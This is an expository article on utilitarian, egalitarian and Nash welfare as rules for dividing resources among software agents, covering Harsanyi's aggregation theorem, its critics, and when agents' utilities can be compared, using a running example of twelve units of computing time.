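# Utilitarian collective utility maximisation as a design principle for multi-agent computer systems

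## What it means for a system of agents to maximise total utility

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, each choose their actions according to their own goals or instructions. Many agents act on someone's behalf. For example, a trading agent buys and sells for its owner, and a scheduling agent books machine time for a research group. Agents in the same system usually compete for scarce resources, such as processors or bandwidth, so the designer has to decide what counts as a good division. One long-standing answer is to choose the outcome with the largest total utility, where each agent's utility is a number for how good the outcome is for that agent. This answer comes from utilitarian moral philosophy by way of welfare economics, the branch of economics that assesses how well off a society is as a whole.

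### The definitions

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) starts from a finite set of at least two agents and a finite set of resources that agents cannot split or share. An allocation A gives each agent i a bundle of resources A(i), with every resource going to exactly one agent. Each agent has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a real number to every possible bundle. The agent's utility is the number assigned to the bundle it holds, so it doesn't depend on what other agents hold.

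With n agents, every allocation produces a list of n utilities. A collective utility function turns such a list into one number for the whole society, in the definition that Endriss (2006), in *Social Choice and Welfare*, a set of lecture slides, takes over from the economist Hervé Moulin. Three of these functions matter most:

- Utilitarian welfare, or simply the total: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Egalitarian welfare, or max-min: the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ, which is the utility of the worst-off agent.
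- Nash welfare: the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

The product of the agents' utilities makes sense only while all utilities are positive. It rises when one agent gains and no other loses, and also when a fixed total is spread more evenly. For example, 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6, though both pairs add up to 8.

People often describe the utilitarian aim as maximising average utility. When the number of agents is fixed, this favours the same outcome as maximising the total, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The two aims can favour different outcomes when the designer can add or remove agents. For example, three agents with utility 10 each have a total of 30 and an average of 10. Adding a fourth agent with utility 2 raises the total to 32 but lowers the average to 8.

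### Twelve units of computing time

Suppose agents A and B share twelve units of computing time. Each unit adds 3 to A's utility if A receives it, or 1 to B's if B does. If A receives x units, A's utility is 3x, B's is 12 − x, and the total is 12 + 2x. Each unit moved from B to A adds 2 to the total, so the total is highest when A has all the time.

Max-min gives a quite different result, x = 3, because the lower of the two utilities is highest when they are equal (3x = 12 − x). The Nash product, 3x(12 − x), is largest at x = 6.

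| Function maximised | Units to A, B | Utilities of A, B | Total | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12, 0 | 36, 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 3, 9 | 9, 9 | 18 | 9 | 81 |
| Product | 6, 6 | 18, 6 | 24 | 6 | 108 |

B ends up with nothing under the first rule because A's gain per unit never falls. If A could use only eight units, the other four would add more utility if they went to B, and the best total would be 24 + 4 = 28. In general, the utilitarian rule requires each unit to go wherever it adds the most utility. Whether this leaves an agent with nothing depends on the shape of the utility functions, and it does when the gain per unit is constant.

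### Three neighbouring ideas

Pareto optimality is the criterion most easily confused with maximising total utility. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Every outcome with the largest possible total is Pareto optimal, because if one agent could gain without another losing, the total could be higher. But a Pareto optimal outcome can have a much smaller total. With the twelve units, the criterion rules out only allocations that leave a unit idle. All thirteen ways of handing out the units in full are Pareto optimal, including the one that gives B everything, where the total is 12, a third of the maximum.

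The difference between the two matters in practice when agents can refuse a deal. In *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, Endriss and Maudet describe a minimal case in which one of two agents holds the only resource but values it less than the other does. Handing it over would raise the total, but a self-interested holder has no reason to agree. B is in the same position with every unit it owns. Endriss and Maudet think it more realistic to aim for Pareto optimality when agents cannot pay each other. Endriss and colleagues prove that selfish trading can reach the maximum total if payments are possible.

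A system can also have a single goal and no separate utilities. *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) describes an older style of distributed problem-solving in which a design team breaks one problem into pieces and assigns them to agents. Those agents are benevolent by construction, because their goals are the system's goals. Suppose A and B render frames of the same film, and A is three times as fast. The arithmetic of the example is unchanged, but 36 is now the number of finished frames, and B's zero harms no one. The utilitarian principle has moral content only where the numbers stand for separate interests, and a designer can overlook this because the optimisation problem looks identical in both cases.

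Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, describe designing each agent to maximise its own utility as the dominant philosophy in agent design. Such agents are called "utility-maximising", which is easily confused with "utilitarian". Left to themselves, two self-interested agents would each try to take all twelve units, and the outcome would depend on the rules of access. Self-interested agents are still compatible with a utilitarian system, because total utility is used to rank outcomes for the whole system, and the individual agents can reason in different ways. A central solver might compute the best allocation, each agent might weigh the others' interests in its own decisions, or selfish agents might trade under rules that happen to lead to the maximum.

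### How the idea entered computing

Early on, welfare economics entered agent design through the second of those routes, building concern for others into each agent. In February 1997, Jennings and Campos proposed in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* that computer systems could be described at a "social level", which covers the aspects of behaviour that arise only among several agents. They placed it directly above the "knowledge level", defined earlier by the computer scientist Allen Newell, at which one explains a program's behaviour by its goals and knowledge rather than its code.

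At Newell's knowledge level, an agent follows the principle of rationality, selecting an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Jennings and Campos proposed a social counterpart, the principle of social rationality. As David and colleagues quote it, a member of a responsible society may select an action "whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss". Joint benefit combines the benefit to the agent with the benefit to the overall system.

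This principle is weaker than maximisation in two ways. It permits actions without requiring them, and it accepts any action that meets a threshold, whereas a maximiser would look for the best one. Starting from the even split of six units each, moving one unit to A passes the test because it gains 3 and loses 1. Agents that stopped there would have complied fully with the principle, but their total would be 26, ten short of the maximum.

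David and colleagues objected to the principle on other grounds. They thought that such an abstract principle should refer to goals, as Newell's does, because calculating utility is a detail of how a particular agent works and takes a lot of computation. They also objected that the principle hard-wires one aim into every agent, so that no agent could set it aside for a competing goal. They replaced it with a set of rules about when an agent may adopt another's goal. Their complaint about computation is fair, but they are less convincing on the main point. They argue that it is easier to find an action that helps a large set of other agents' goals than one that maximises the others' utility, yet counting how many goals an action helps is already a sum in which every goal is worth one.

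Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, took the idea further the same year, arguing that individual utility maximisation may be the wrong basis for designing multi-agent systems. Their later framework has an explicit formula. Agent i scores each possible action a by

Wᵢ(a) = λᵢ · uᵢ(a) + λₛ · (sum of u′ₖ(a) over all other agents k)

where λᵢ is the weight on its own utility and λₛ the weight on everyone else's. The mark on u′ₖ signals an estimate, because in practice no agent knows the others' utility functions. The form comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on rational preference.

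Hogg and Jennings name five attitudes by the weights an agent gives to its own utility and to that of others: selfish (1 and 0), selfish tendency (0.75 and 0.25), balanced (0.5 and 0.5), social tendency (0.25 and 0.75) and selfless (0 and 1). Only the balanced agent is utilitarian, because its score is half the total utility and so ranks actions in the same order as the total. The selfless agent is not, because utilitarianism in this sense means impartiality and the selfless agent leaves itself out of the sum. In the computing-time example, a selfless A counts B's gain of 1 but ignores its own loss of 3, so it gives B a unit and lowers the total by 2. A balanced A keeps the unit. A balanced B gives up its units because A's gain of 3 outweighs its own loss of 1, while a selfish B keeps them.

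Small-scale experiments support this. Hogg and Jennings used Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in a park, with six agents that each guarded a region and controlled one, two or three bulldozers. An agent with a fire could ask to borrow another's bulldozer, but this took time and left the lender less ready for its own fires. They measured each agent's utility by the land lost in its region, and the system's utility by the land lost across the whole park. Each run had between two and six randomly generated fires, and the results are averages over twelve runs. When all agents had the same attitude, balanced agents lost the least land overall. Selfless agents did worse because they never asked for help, even when others had idle bulldozers. Selfish agents did worse still because they wasted time on requests that other selfish agents would always refuse.

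With hectares of burnt land as the unit, Hogg and Jennings could assume that the agents' utilities were comparable, which is harder to assume when agents act for people with different aims. System size was another limit, since they considered it feasible to work out every other agent's utility in systems of tens of agents, but impractical in most cases with hundreds or thousands. The journal version, *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (Hogg and Jennings, 2001), added a control layer that adjusted the weights to the situation and let an agent under pressure consider only some of its peers. The individual agent's results improved by almost half in some settings. The park as a whole also lost less land, so agents served total utility better when they did not always compute everyone's welfare.

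### Choosing the function for the application

By the mid-2000s, multi-agent researchers usually assumed the utilitarian definition of social welfare, total utility, as Endriss and colleagues remark, citing several of the field's best-known works. Welfare economists, by contrast, had compared rival definitions and given a prominent place to egalitarian welfare, which they associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

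Endriss and Maudet proposed bringing that wider choice into computing under the name "welfare engineering". The designer first chooses or invents a measure of social welfare that suits the application, then designs the agents' behaviour and the negotiation rules so that the agents' local decisions lead to outcomes that are good by that measure. Endriss and Maudet motivate the first step with Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They point out that this exercise is highly abstract for human societies but practical for software. Anyone about to send an agent to negotiate for them would want to know the principles on which the system operates, because they will have to accept the result.

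In their view, the appropriate measure of welfare depends on what the system is for. One of their examples is an Earth observation satellite that several owners have funded jointly and whose use their agents must divide. Each owner should get a fair share, so egalitarian welfare may be the most appropriate measure. Their other example is an electronic marketplace where the agents have no commitments to one another, so egalitarian principles seem to have little relevance. For this case, the original paper recommends at least Pareto optimality. The longer paper by Endriss and colleagues says in its introduction that the utilitarian total would reflect the overall profit, but its conclusion returns to Pareto optimality. The inconsistency is understandable, because traders can refuse a deal that would raise the total at their expense.

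Whether an allocation worth 36 to A and 0 to B is defensible depends on facts outside the utility functions. If the owners of A and B had each paid for half of the computer, the allocation would be hard to defend to B's owner, for a reason that the utilities per unit, 3 and 1, don't capture. If the owners were strangers buying time from a commercial provider, and 3 and 1 were their profits per unit, giving A everything would have the same result as an ordinary sale to the higher bidder.

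Some applications need welfare measures that would be indefensible if applied to people. In *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering* (August 2005), Endriss and Maudet describe "elitist" welfare, the utility of the best-off agent. It suits a designer who gives several agents the same goal and needs only one to reach it as quickly as possible.

Endriss and colleagues write that, for artificial agents, choosing a measure is a "clear-cut (albeit not necessarily simple) technical design decision". That is right for the elitist case, where the agents that fail don't represent anyone's interests. But the choice is not purely technical for the satellite, because it decides how much each paying owner receives. The 2005 article is more cautious. It lists the "ethics" of multi-agent systems among the open questions and says that welfare engineering is still a long way from being a full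 design method.

Later work on AI ethics often discusses utilitarianism, though not always in the same sense. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024) reviews the AI and computer science literature and arranges the ethical principles found there into a taxonomy of 21, of which utilitarianism is among the more commonly discussed. But most attempts to make agents act on utilitarianism concern a single decision-maker. The review lists fourteen papers on utilitarian choices by an individual agent, six on a central mechanism that decides for several agents, and only four on agents that reach decisions among themselves.

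The earlier version of the survey, *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), shows how loosely programmers have applied the label. Some of the systems it describes construct a utility function and select the option with the largest sum, but one by Limarga and colleagues compares actions by the value of their worst consequence. If each agent's utility counts as one consequence, that procedure would choose the 9 and 9 split for A and B, which is the max-min answer.

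## Arguments for adding utilities together

The total, the minimum and the product each favoured a different division of the same twelve units of computing time, so a designer who chooses the total needs a reason to add utilities rather than combine them another way. The early utilitarians didn't give one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person but never justified the summing. The best-known justification is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which is also the source of Hogg and Jennings's weighted formula.

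### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A job that has a 0.7 chance of finishing tonight and otherwise fails is a prospect. Harsanyi assumed three things:

- Each individual's preferences over prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences over prospects obey the same axioms. "Society" here means whatever ranking a moral observer, or a designer, uses for the whole group.
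- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms. Completeness means that one can compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out cyclic rankings. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

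An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks prospects by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between six hours of machine time and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, six hours has utility 0.8. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, and their zero and unit are arbitrary.

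From the three premises it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' VNM utilities, plus a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people, and the same reasoning works for agents A and B. Take any outcome that gives A utility a and B utility b, and compare two prospects:

| | With probability ½ | With probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Together | A gets a, B gets b | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
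| Apart | A gets a, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets b |

Either way, A has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0, and B has a half chance of b and a half chance of 0. Both are indifferent, so society must be too. Write S(a, b) for society's utility and set S(0, 0) to 0. Equal expected utilities then mean that

S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b).

A is also indifferent between utility a for certain and a gamble that gives its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. If B stays at 0 throughout, society is indifferent as well, so S(a, 0) = a · S(1, 0). The same holds for B, which gives

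S(a, b) = a · S(1, 0) + b · S(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum whose weights are S(1, 0) and S(0, 1). The utilities are added because the premises make the group's ranking follow the arithmetic of probability. This short proof assumes that one agent's result can change while the other's stays fixed. Proofs without that assumption use linear algebra to reach the same formula, but the weights may not be unique.

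The theorem doesn't fix the weights. With Pareto indifference alone, they can be negative, so that society counts someone's gain as a loss. Stronger premises restrict their signs, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If society ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every individual does, no weight is negative. If society also strictly prefers a prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one, every weight is positive.

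Even if all weights must be positive, their sizes can change the allocation. With equal weights, A gets all the computing time, but a weight of 4 on B's utility gives all of it to B without violating any premise. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) obtains equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, under which society is indifferent when individuals swap utility levels. But that axiom makes sense only if a utility of 5 means the same for A as for B, which expected utility theory does not establish. Other theorems derive the sum directly from assumptions about which comparisons between individuals are meaningful.

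### Choosing from behind a veil

Harsanyi had published a separate argument in 1953. In it, an observer ranks outcomes with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer obeys the expected-utility axioms and, in each person's place, would rank prospects as that person does. The observer's expected utility is then the average of the n people's utilities, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. For a fixed group, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

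An observer with an equal chance of being A or B expects a utility of 18 if A gets all twelve units, 12 if they split the units evenly, and 9 under max-min. So the observer gives everything to A and accepts a 50% chance of getting nothing. Rawls used a similar veil of ignorance to reach max-min, because he thought people behind it should not rely on probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst position. Someone who always chose this way would turn down any gain, however large and likely, to avoid a slightly worse worst case.

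In software, owners can actually have an equal chance of being in either agent's position. If two owners swap the roles of A and B at random every day, each averages 18 when the system maximises total utility, and self-interest is enough reason to accept that rule. An owner who always has agent B never benefits from A's position, so the argument for that owner has to rest on impartiality alone.

### Are the premises acceptable?

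People often violate the expected-utility axioms. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention experimental doubts about the axioms and a theoretical doubt, that people may have to make plans before a lottery is settled. A young man awaiting a military draft lottery has to decide about college and marriage first, so the uncertainty itself leaves him worse off. Harsanyi dealt with violations by using the preferences that people would have with perfect information and perfect logic. This keeps the premise that preferences satisfy the axioms but makes the utilities harder to observe.

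The stronger versions of the Pareto premise are open to objection when they cover gambles. Suppose A and B can either take five units each for certain or toss a coin for all twelve. A's expected utility is 18 from the toss and 15 from the certain division, and B's is 6 and 5. Both do better in expectation with the toss, so the premise implies that society should prefer it, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Someone who values equality in the final outcome can reject the premise for this reason.

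*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, uses the same conflict to argue for adding utilities. It discusses a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, and warns that any rule other than a sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. A system that maximised the expected minimum would indeed choose five units each. But that choice is bad for everyone only before the toss, since the loser would have been better off with five units.

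Differences in belief cause a separate problem. Suppose A is 90% sure that demand will be high tomorrow and B is 90% sure that it will be low. Both will welcome a contract that gives A all twelve units if demand is high and B all twelve if it is low, because each expects 10.8 units instead of six. They accept it only because they disagree about demand, and at least one of them is badly wrong. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is inappropriate when the people a system serves hold different beliefs. To remain Pareto optimal according to each person's own beliefs, the system has to shift weight over time towards those whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

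### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967) raised the most famous objection to the premise that society should obey the expected-utility axioms, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In his example, a government has one indivisible item and two identical people, A and B, who want it. It can give the item to A or toss a coin to choose between them. If A having the item is exactly as good as B having it, the independence axiom makes the two policies equally good. Total expected utility is also equal, at 1 + 0 for the first policy and ½ + ½ for the second. Yet many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

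If an item is worth the same to agents A and B, a designer can toss a coin to decide who gets it without lowering the total utility. But if the item is worth 1.01 to A and 1 to B, maximising the total gives it to A every time, and a designer who still wants to toss a coin has to accept a slightly lower total on average.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that birth and personal history are already a lottery, and asked why a bureaucratic one should be any fairer. Defenders of the coin toss must also explain why, if A wins, they shouldn't toss again. Epstein and Segal reply that the claims are no longer equal after a fair toss, so the reason for tossing no longer applies.

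Epstein and Segal consider a planner who divides one unit of health and two units of money between two people to maximise the product of their utilities, u₁u₂. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If the first person wins the health, keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2 (product 24), while giving the loser all the money gives 10 and 3 (product 30). A planner who forgot the toss would therefore abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal avoid this by changing the social function after the toss to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, under which the original plan scores 172 and the deviation 156. This solves the problem, but a system that uses it has to record the chances each agent has already had.

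In place of independence, Epstein and Segal assume a weaker symmetry condition and a positive preference for randomising when individuals' interests conflict. Social welfare then becomes a quadratic function of expected utilities. A symmetric version for two agents is

W = c(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with c at least 0 and below 1.

Giving the item to A scores c, while tossing a coin for it scores (1 + c)/2, which is higher. At c = 1 the formula becomes (u₁ + u₂)² and ranks outcomes in the same order as total utility, so the preference for the coin disappears.

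Another reply is to keep the sum but count fair treatment as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss is better for B than never having had a chance. In software, the designer would have to add this, because the standard definition makes an agent's utility depend only on the bundle it holds, not on how it came to hold it.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. VNM utilities describe choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives are going. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two scales match, so Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem". John Weymark added that expected utility is only one way to represent the underlying preferences. Replacing each VNM utility with its cube, for example, would represent the same preferences, but society's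 function would no longer be a plain sum.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case where utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the total utility is about 3.2, although the total well-being is the same. Adding these utilities gives prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

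The gap closes under Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them higher expected well-being. But the hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling a person's well-being or reducing it to zero is as good for them as keeping the well-being they have, which is hard to believe.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was quibbling over words. He argued that if VNM utilities represent people's interests in every policy decision, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the utilitarianism. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was still right, because "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory. Comparing amounts of it was like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without specifying length, area or volume. If Greaves is right, VNM utility is a legitimate way to make the idea precise, and utilitarianism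 had no more exact form that Harsanyi failed to capture.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a formal argument for adding utilities. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. It follows that the welfare numbers must be VNM utilities, and that anyone else who meets the conditions maximises a weighted version of the same sum. The argument depends on such an extension existing, which a critic who thinks that welfare and VNM utility diverge will deny.

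A designer who accepts Harsanyi's premises should add up one number for each agent, whichever side is right. The two sides still disagree about whether those numbers should already reflect caution about risk, because the theorem ties that caution to the priority given to the worse off.

### Separate persons

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected to adding utilities across people. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning from a single life to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one person. Nozick added that no social entity exists to enjoy the net gain, only different people, some of whom lose so that others can gain. When A takes all twelve units, the total is 24 higher than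 if B had taken them, but no one is 24 better off, because the difference combines a gain of 36 for A with a loss of 12 for B.

Harsanyi's defenders can answer that no super-person appears in the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto premise as an expression of ethical individualism, since it makes the social ranking depend only on what is good for individuals. That is a fair answer to Nozick's point about social entities, but a weaker one to Rawls, because the theorem also requires society to handle risk as a single rational person would, and this requirement produces the fixed rate of exchange between A's utility and B's.

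The objection doesn't directly support max-min either. When the division changes from utilitarian to max-min, A loses 27 and B gains 9, so this also imposes a loss on one person for the sake of another. Nozick rejected both patterns and asked whether people had acquired their holdings justly and exchanged them voluntarily.

### When the individuals are programs

Several of these difficulties are smaller when the individuals are programs. An agent that scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected score obeys the expected-utility axioms by construction. Its VNM utility is the score the designer wrote, up to the choice of zero and unit, so Sen's gap between the two disappears. The designer can also remove the problem of conflicting beliefs by giving all the agents the same forecast. An agent that works from written instructions, such as one built on a language model, is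 not guaranteed to obey the axioms.

Which moral arguments apply to adding agents' scores depends on what the scores represent. If a score represents a user's interest, all of them apply, including the objection about separate persons. A company's score may be its profit. Profits are easy to add, but equal profits can mean very different things for the people behind each company. Some scores represent nobody's interest. For example, a program that clears old files may have a utility function only because that was a convenient way to control it.

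In that last case the Pareto premise has no moral basis, because a higher score for the file-clearing program isn't good for anyone in itself. Anonymity would be absurd, since it would give the program the same standing as a patient whose agent is booking a scan. The designer can still add up the scores, but the weights are then engineering settings, chosen for their effect on the people who use the system.

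*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers cite the theorem to justify building AI systems that maximise a weighted sum of many people's preferences, and criticises the practice on practical, political and foundational grounds. This use of the theorem is much more ambitious than the file-clearing example, because a designer can stipulate a program's utility function but has to discover a person's, and a person may not have one.

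### Sums that separate machines can compute

Engineers also have a reason to add utilities together that does not depend on moral philosophy. If a change affects only one agent, the change in the total equals the change in that agent's utility. A machine with information about only one agent can therefore calculate how much giving that agent an extra unit of a resource would add to the total. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding rules for automatic controllers, which repeatedly adjust an allocation as measurements come in. When the goal is to maximise the total, each agent's part of the adjustment depends only on that agent's measurements, and a shared step then keeps the whole allocation within the budget.

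A minimum is less convenient than a sum. Finding the smallest of the utilities reported by separate machines is easy, but no machine can determine from its own data whether helping its agent would raise the minimum, because that depends on whether another agent is worse off. The controller has to keep identifying the worst-off agent, and its adjustments can jump when a different agent becomes worst off. The Gini coefficient is even harder to divide between machines because it depends on the differences between all pairs of agents. It can also favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. In an example from Hall and colleagues, costs of 3 and 3 look better than costs of 1 and 2 because their Gini coefficient is 0 rather than 1/6.

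Nash welfare has the same advantage, because the sum of logarithms also splits into one term per agent. Under any rule, the split fails when agents interfere with each other. In Hall and colleagues' model of a wireless network, raising the transmitting power for one video stream lowers the data rate of the others, so no machine can evaluate the effect of its own power in isolation.

Sums have a further advantage over both alternatives when decisions repeat under uncertainty. The designer then has to combine results across agents, over time and across possible outcomes, and with a sum the order of these steps doesn't matter. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a task that comes up twice and that two agents can share. If one agent does it alone, that agent bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears a cost of 8. The table compares three policies by total cost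 and by the largest cost to any agent. The "per round" figure is the sum of the largest costs in each round, while the "overall" figure is the largest of the agents' total costs.

| Policy | Expected total | Largest expected cost, per round | Expected largest cost, per round | Largest expected cost, overall | Expected largest cost, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
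| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

A designer who cares about the worst-off agent has to decide which of the last four columns matters, because the best policy depends on the column. Using the total avoids this decision, but only by ignoring the differences. The total would also be 20 if the same agent did the task both times, so a form of Diamond's objection could arise every day in a scheduler.

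The same property makes sums fit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this setting. A standard reward depends only on the current step. The paper shows that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward of this kind can express the alternatives to a weighted sum that the paper examines. A designer who wants one of those alternatives needs a different training method.

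*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that even a sum stops fitting the standard method when the agents value the future differently. Suppose A values a reward at each step 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier, and B values it 0.5 times as much. After ten steps, a unit of reward to B counts for about 0.3% as much as a unit to A, so the right trade-off between them depends on how much time has passed as well as on the current situation. Sums are also attractive when agents might lie, because Kevin Roberts proved that under broad conditions a truthful mechanism has to maximise a weighted sum, with a possible bonus for particular outcomes.

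## Whether one agent's utility can be compared with another's

In the computing-time example, the total is highest when A gets everything, because each unit of time is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Adding these numbers assumes that they measure the same thing in the same units, which the two utility functions don't guarantee. B's programmer could have recorded B's utility in units a quarter of the size, as one might count money in quarters instead of dollars. B would then score 4 per unit of time but behave exactly as before, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 4 doesn't change which options or gambles it prefers. The largest total, however, would now be 48, reached by giving all twelve units of time to B.

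The Nash product becomes 3x × 4(12 − x), which is four times the old product for every x, so the division that maximises it is still six units each. Max-min now equalises 3x and 4(12 − x), so A gets about 6.9 units and B's share falls from nine units to about 5.1.

A programmer can also move the starting point of the scale, for instance by adding 10 to all of B's utilities to count work that B's owner gets done elsewhere. The table shows the units that A and B receive under each rule.

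| B's utility | Total | Max-min | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 12, 0 | 3, 9 | 6, 6 |
| Multiplied by 4 | 0, 12 | 6.9, 5.1 | 6, 6 |
| Increased by 10 | 12, 0 | 5.5, 6.5 | 11, 1 |

The extra 10 does not affect which division maximises total utility, but under the Nash product it reduces B's share from six units to one. A designer can prevent this by multiplying the agents' gains over a benchmark, such as their utility from receiving no computing time. The 10 then cancels out, and each agent gets six units again.

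### Four levels of comparability

In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) use this sensitivity to choose the rule. The designer decides which changes to the agents' numbers carry no information, such as a change of unit for one agent. An acceptable rule must rank outcomes the same way before and after any such change.

The rule must also meet two conditions. The Pareto condition requires it to rank one outcome above another if every agent is better off in the first. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on the agents' utilities in those two. Sen, Roberts, and the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules remain. Shilov and colleagues state the results for costs, and the table restates them for utilities.

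| Level | Changes that must make no difference | What can be compared across agents | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level | One increasing function, the same for all agents | Who is worse off | Max-min |
| Cardinal non-comparable | A separate scale factor and offset for each agent | Neither gains nor levels | Weighted Nash product of gains over a benchmark |
| Cardinal unit | One scale factor for all, a separate offset for each | Gains and losses | Weighted sum |
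| Cardinal full | One scale factor and one offset for all | Gains, losses and levels | Average utility plus a term for inequality |

At the ordinal level, the designer can tell that B is worse off than A but not by how much, so replacing both agents' utilities with their square roots should change nothing. Yet it changes the split that maximises the total from 12 and 0 to 9 and 3, while the max-min split stays at 3 and 9. The two conditions don't lead to max-min on their own, because, as Hall and colleagues point out, even with equal treatment of agents they also allow a designer to maximise the utility of the median agent or the best-off one. Max-min follows after adding an equity requirement, under which helping a worse-off agent at the expense of a better-off one never makes the outcome worse if it leaves their order intact and affects no one else.

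The cardinal non-comparable level is more troublesome because each agent's utility can be rescaled separately. If A gains and B loses, rescaling can make A's gain arbitrarily large or small relative to B's loss, so the ranking can't depend on their sizes. The only rules left rank outcomes by one agent's utility and ignore everyone else's. To use the Nash product, the designer has to relax independence and let the ranking also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome.

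Full comparability gives the designer more choice, because a rule may use information about who is worse off. One permitted rule is (1 − γ) × average + γ × minimum, with γ between 0 and 1. For A and B, any γ below ½ gives A all twelve units, and any γ above ½ gives the max-min division of 3 and 9. The theorem therefore singles out the sum only for a designer who can compare gains but not levels. A designer who can see that B is worse off needs a further argument for ignoring this and adding the utilities.

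### Why the sum ignores starting points

Adding a constant to B's utility changes the total by the same amount in every outcome, so the order of the outcomes stays the same. Multiplying B's utility alone by a positive constant can change the order, because it changes the size of B's gains and losses relative to A's.

The converse, that comparable gains imply ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities, has a short proof for two agents. Suppose one outcome gives agents A and B utilities of 18 and 6, and another gives them 15 and 9, so both totals are 24. The zero point of each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, so the designer may subtract 15 from A's utility and 6 from B's in both outcomes. This leaves 3 and 0 in the first outcome, and 0 and 3 in the second. If a gain of 3 counts the same whoever receives it, the two outcomes tie. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal totals.

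If one outcome has a higher total, we can lower both agents' utilities in it by the same amount until the totals match. The lowered version then ties with the other outcome. Both agents are better off in the original than in the lowered version, so the original must rank above the other outcome.

The proof assumes the anonymity axiom, which requires the two agents to be treated alike. Without this axiom, the result is a weighted sum, and the weights are as undetermined as Harsanyi's.

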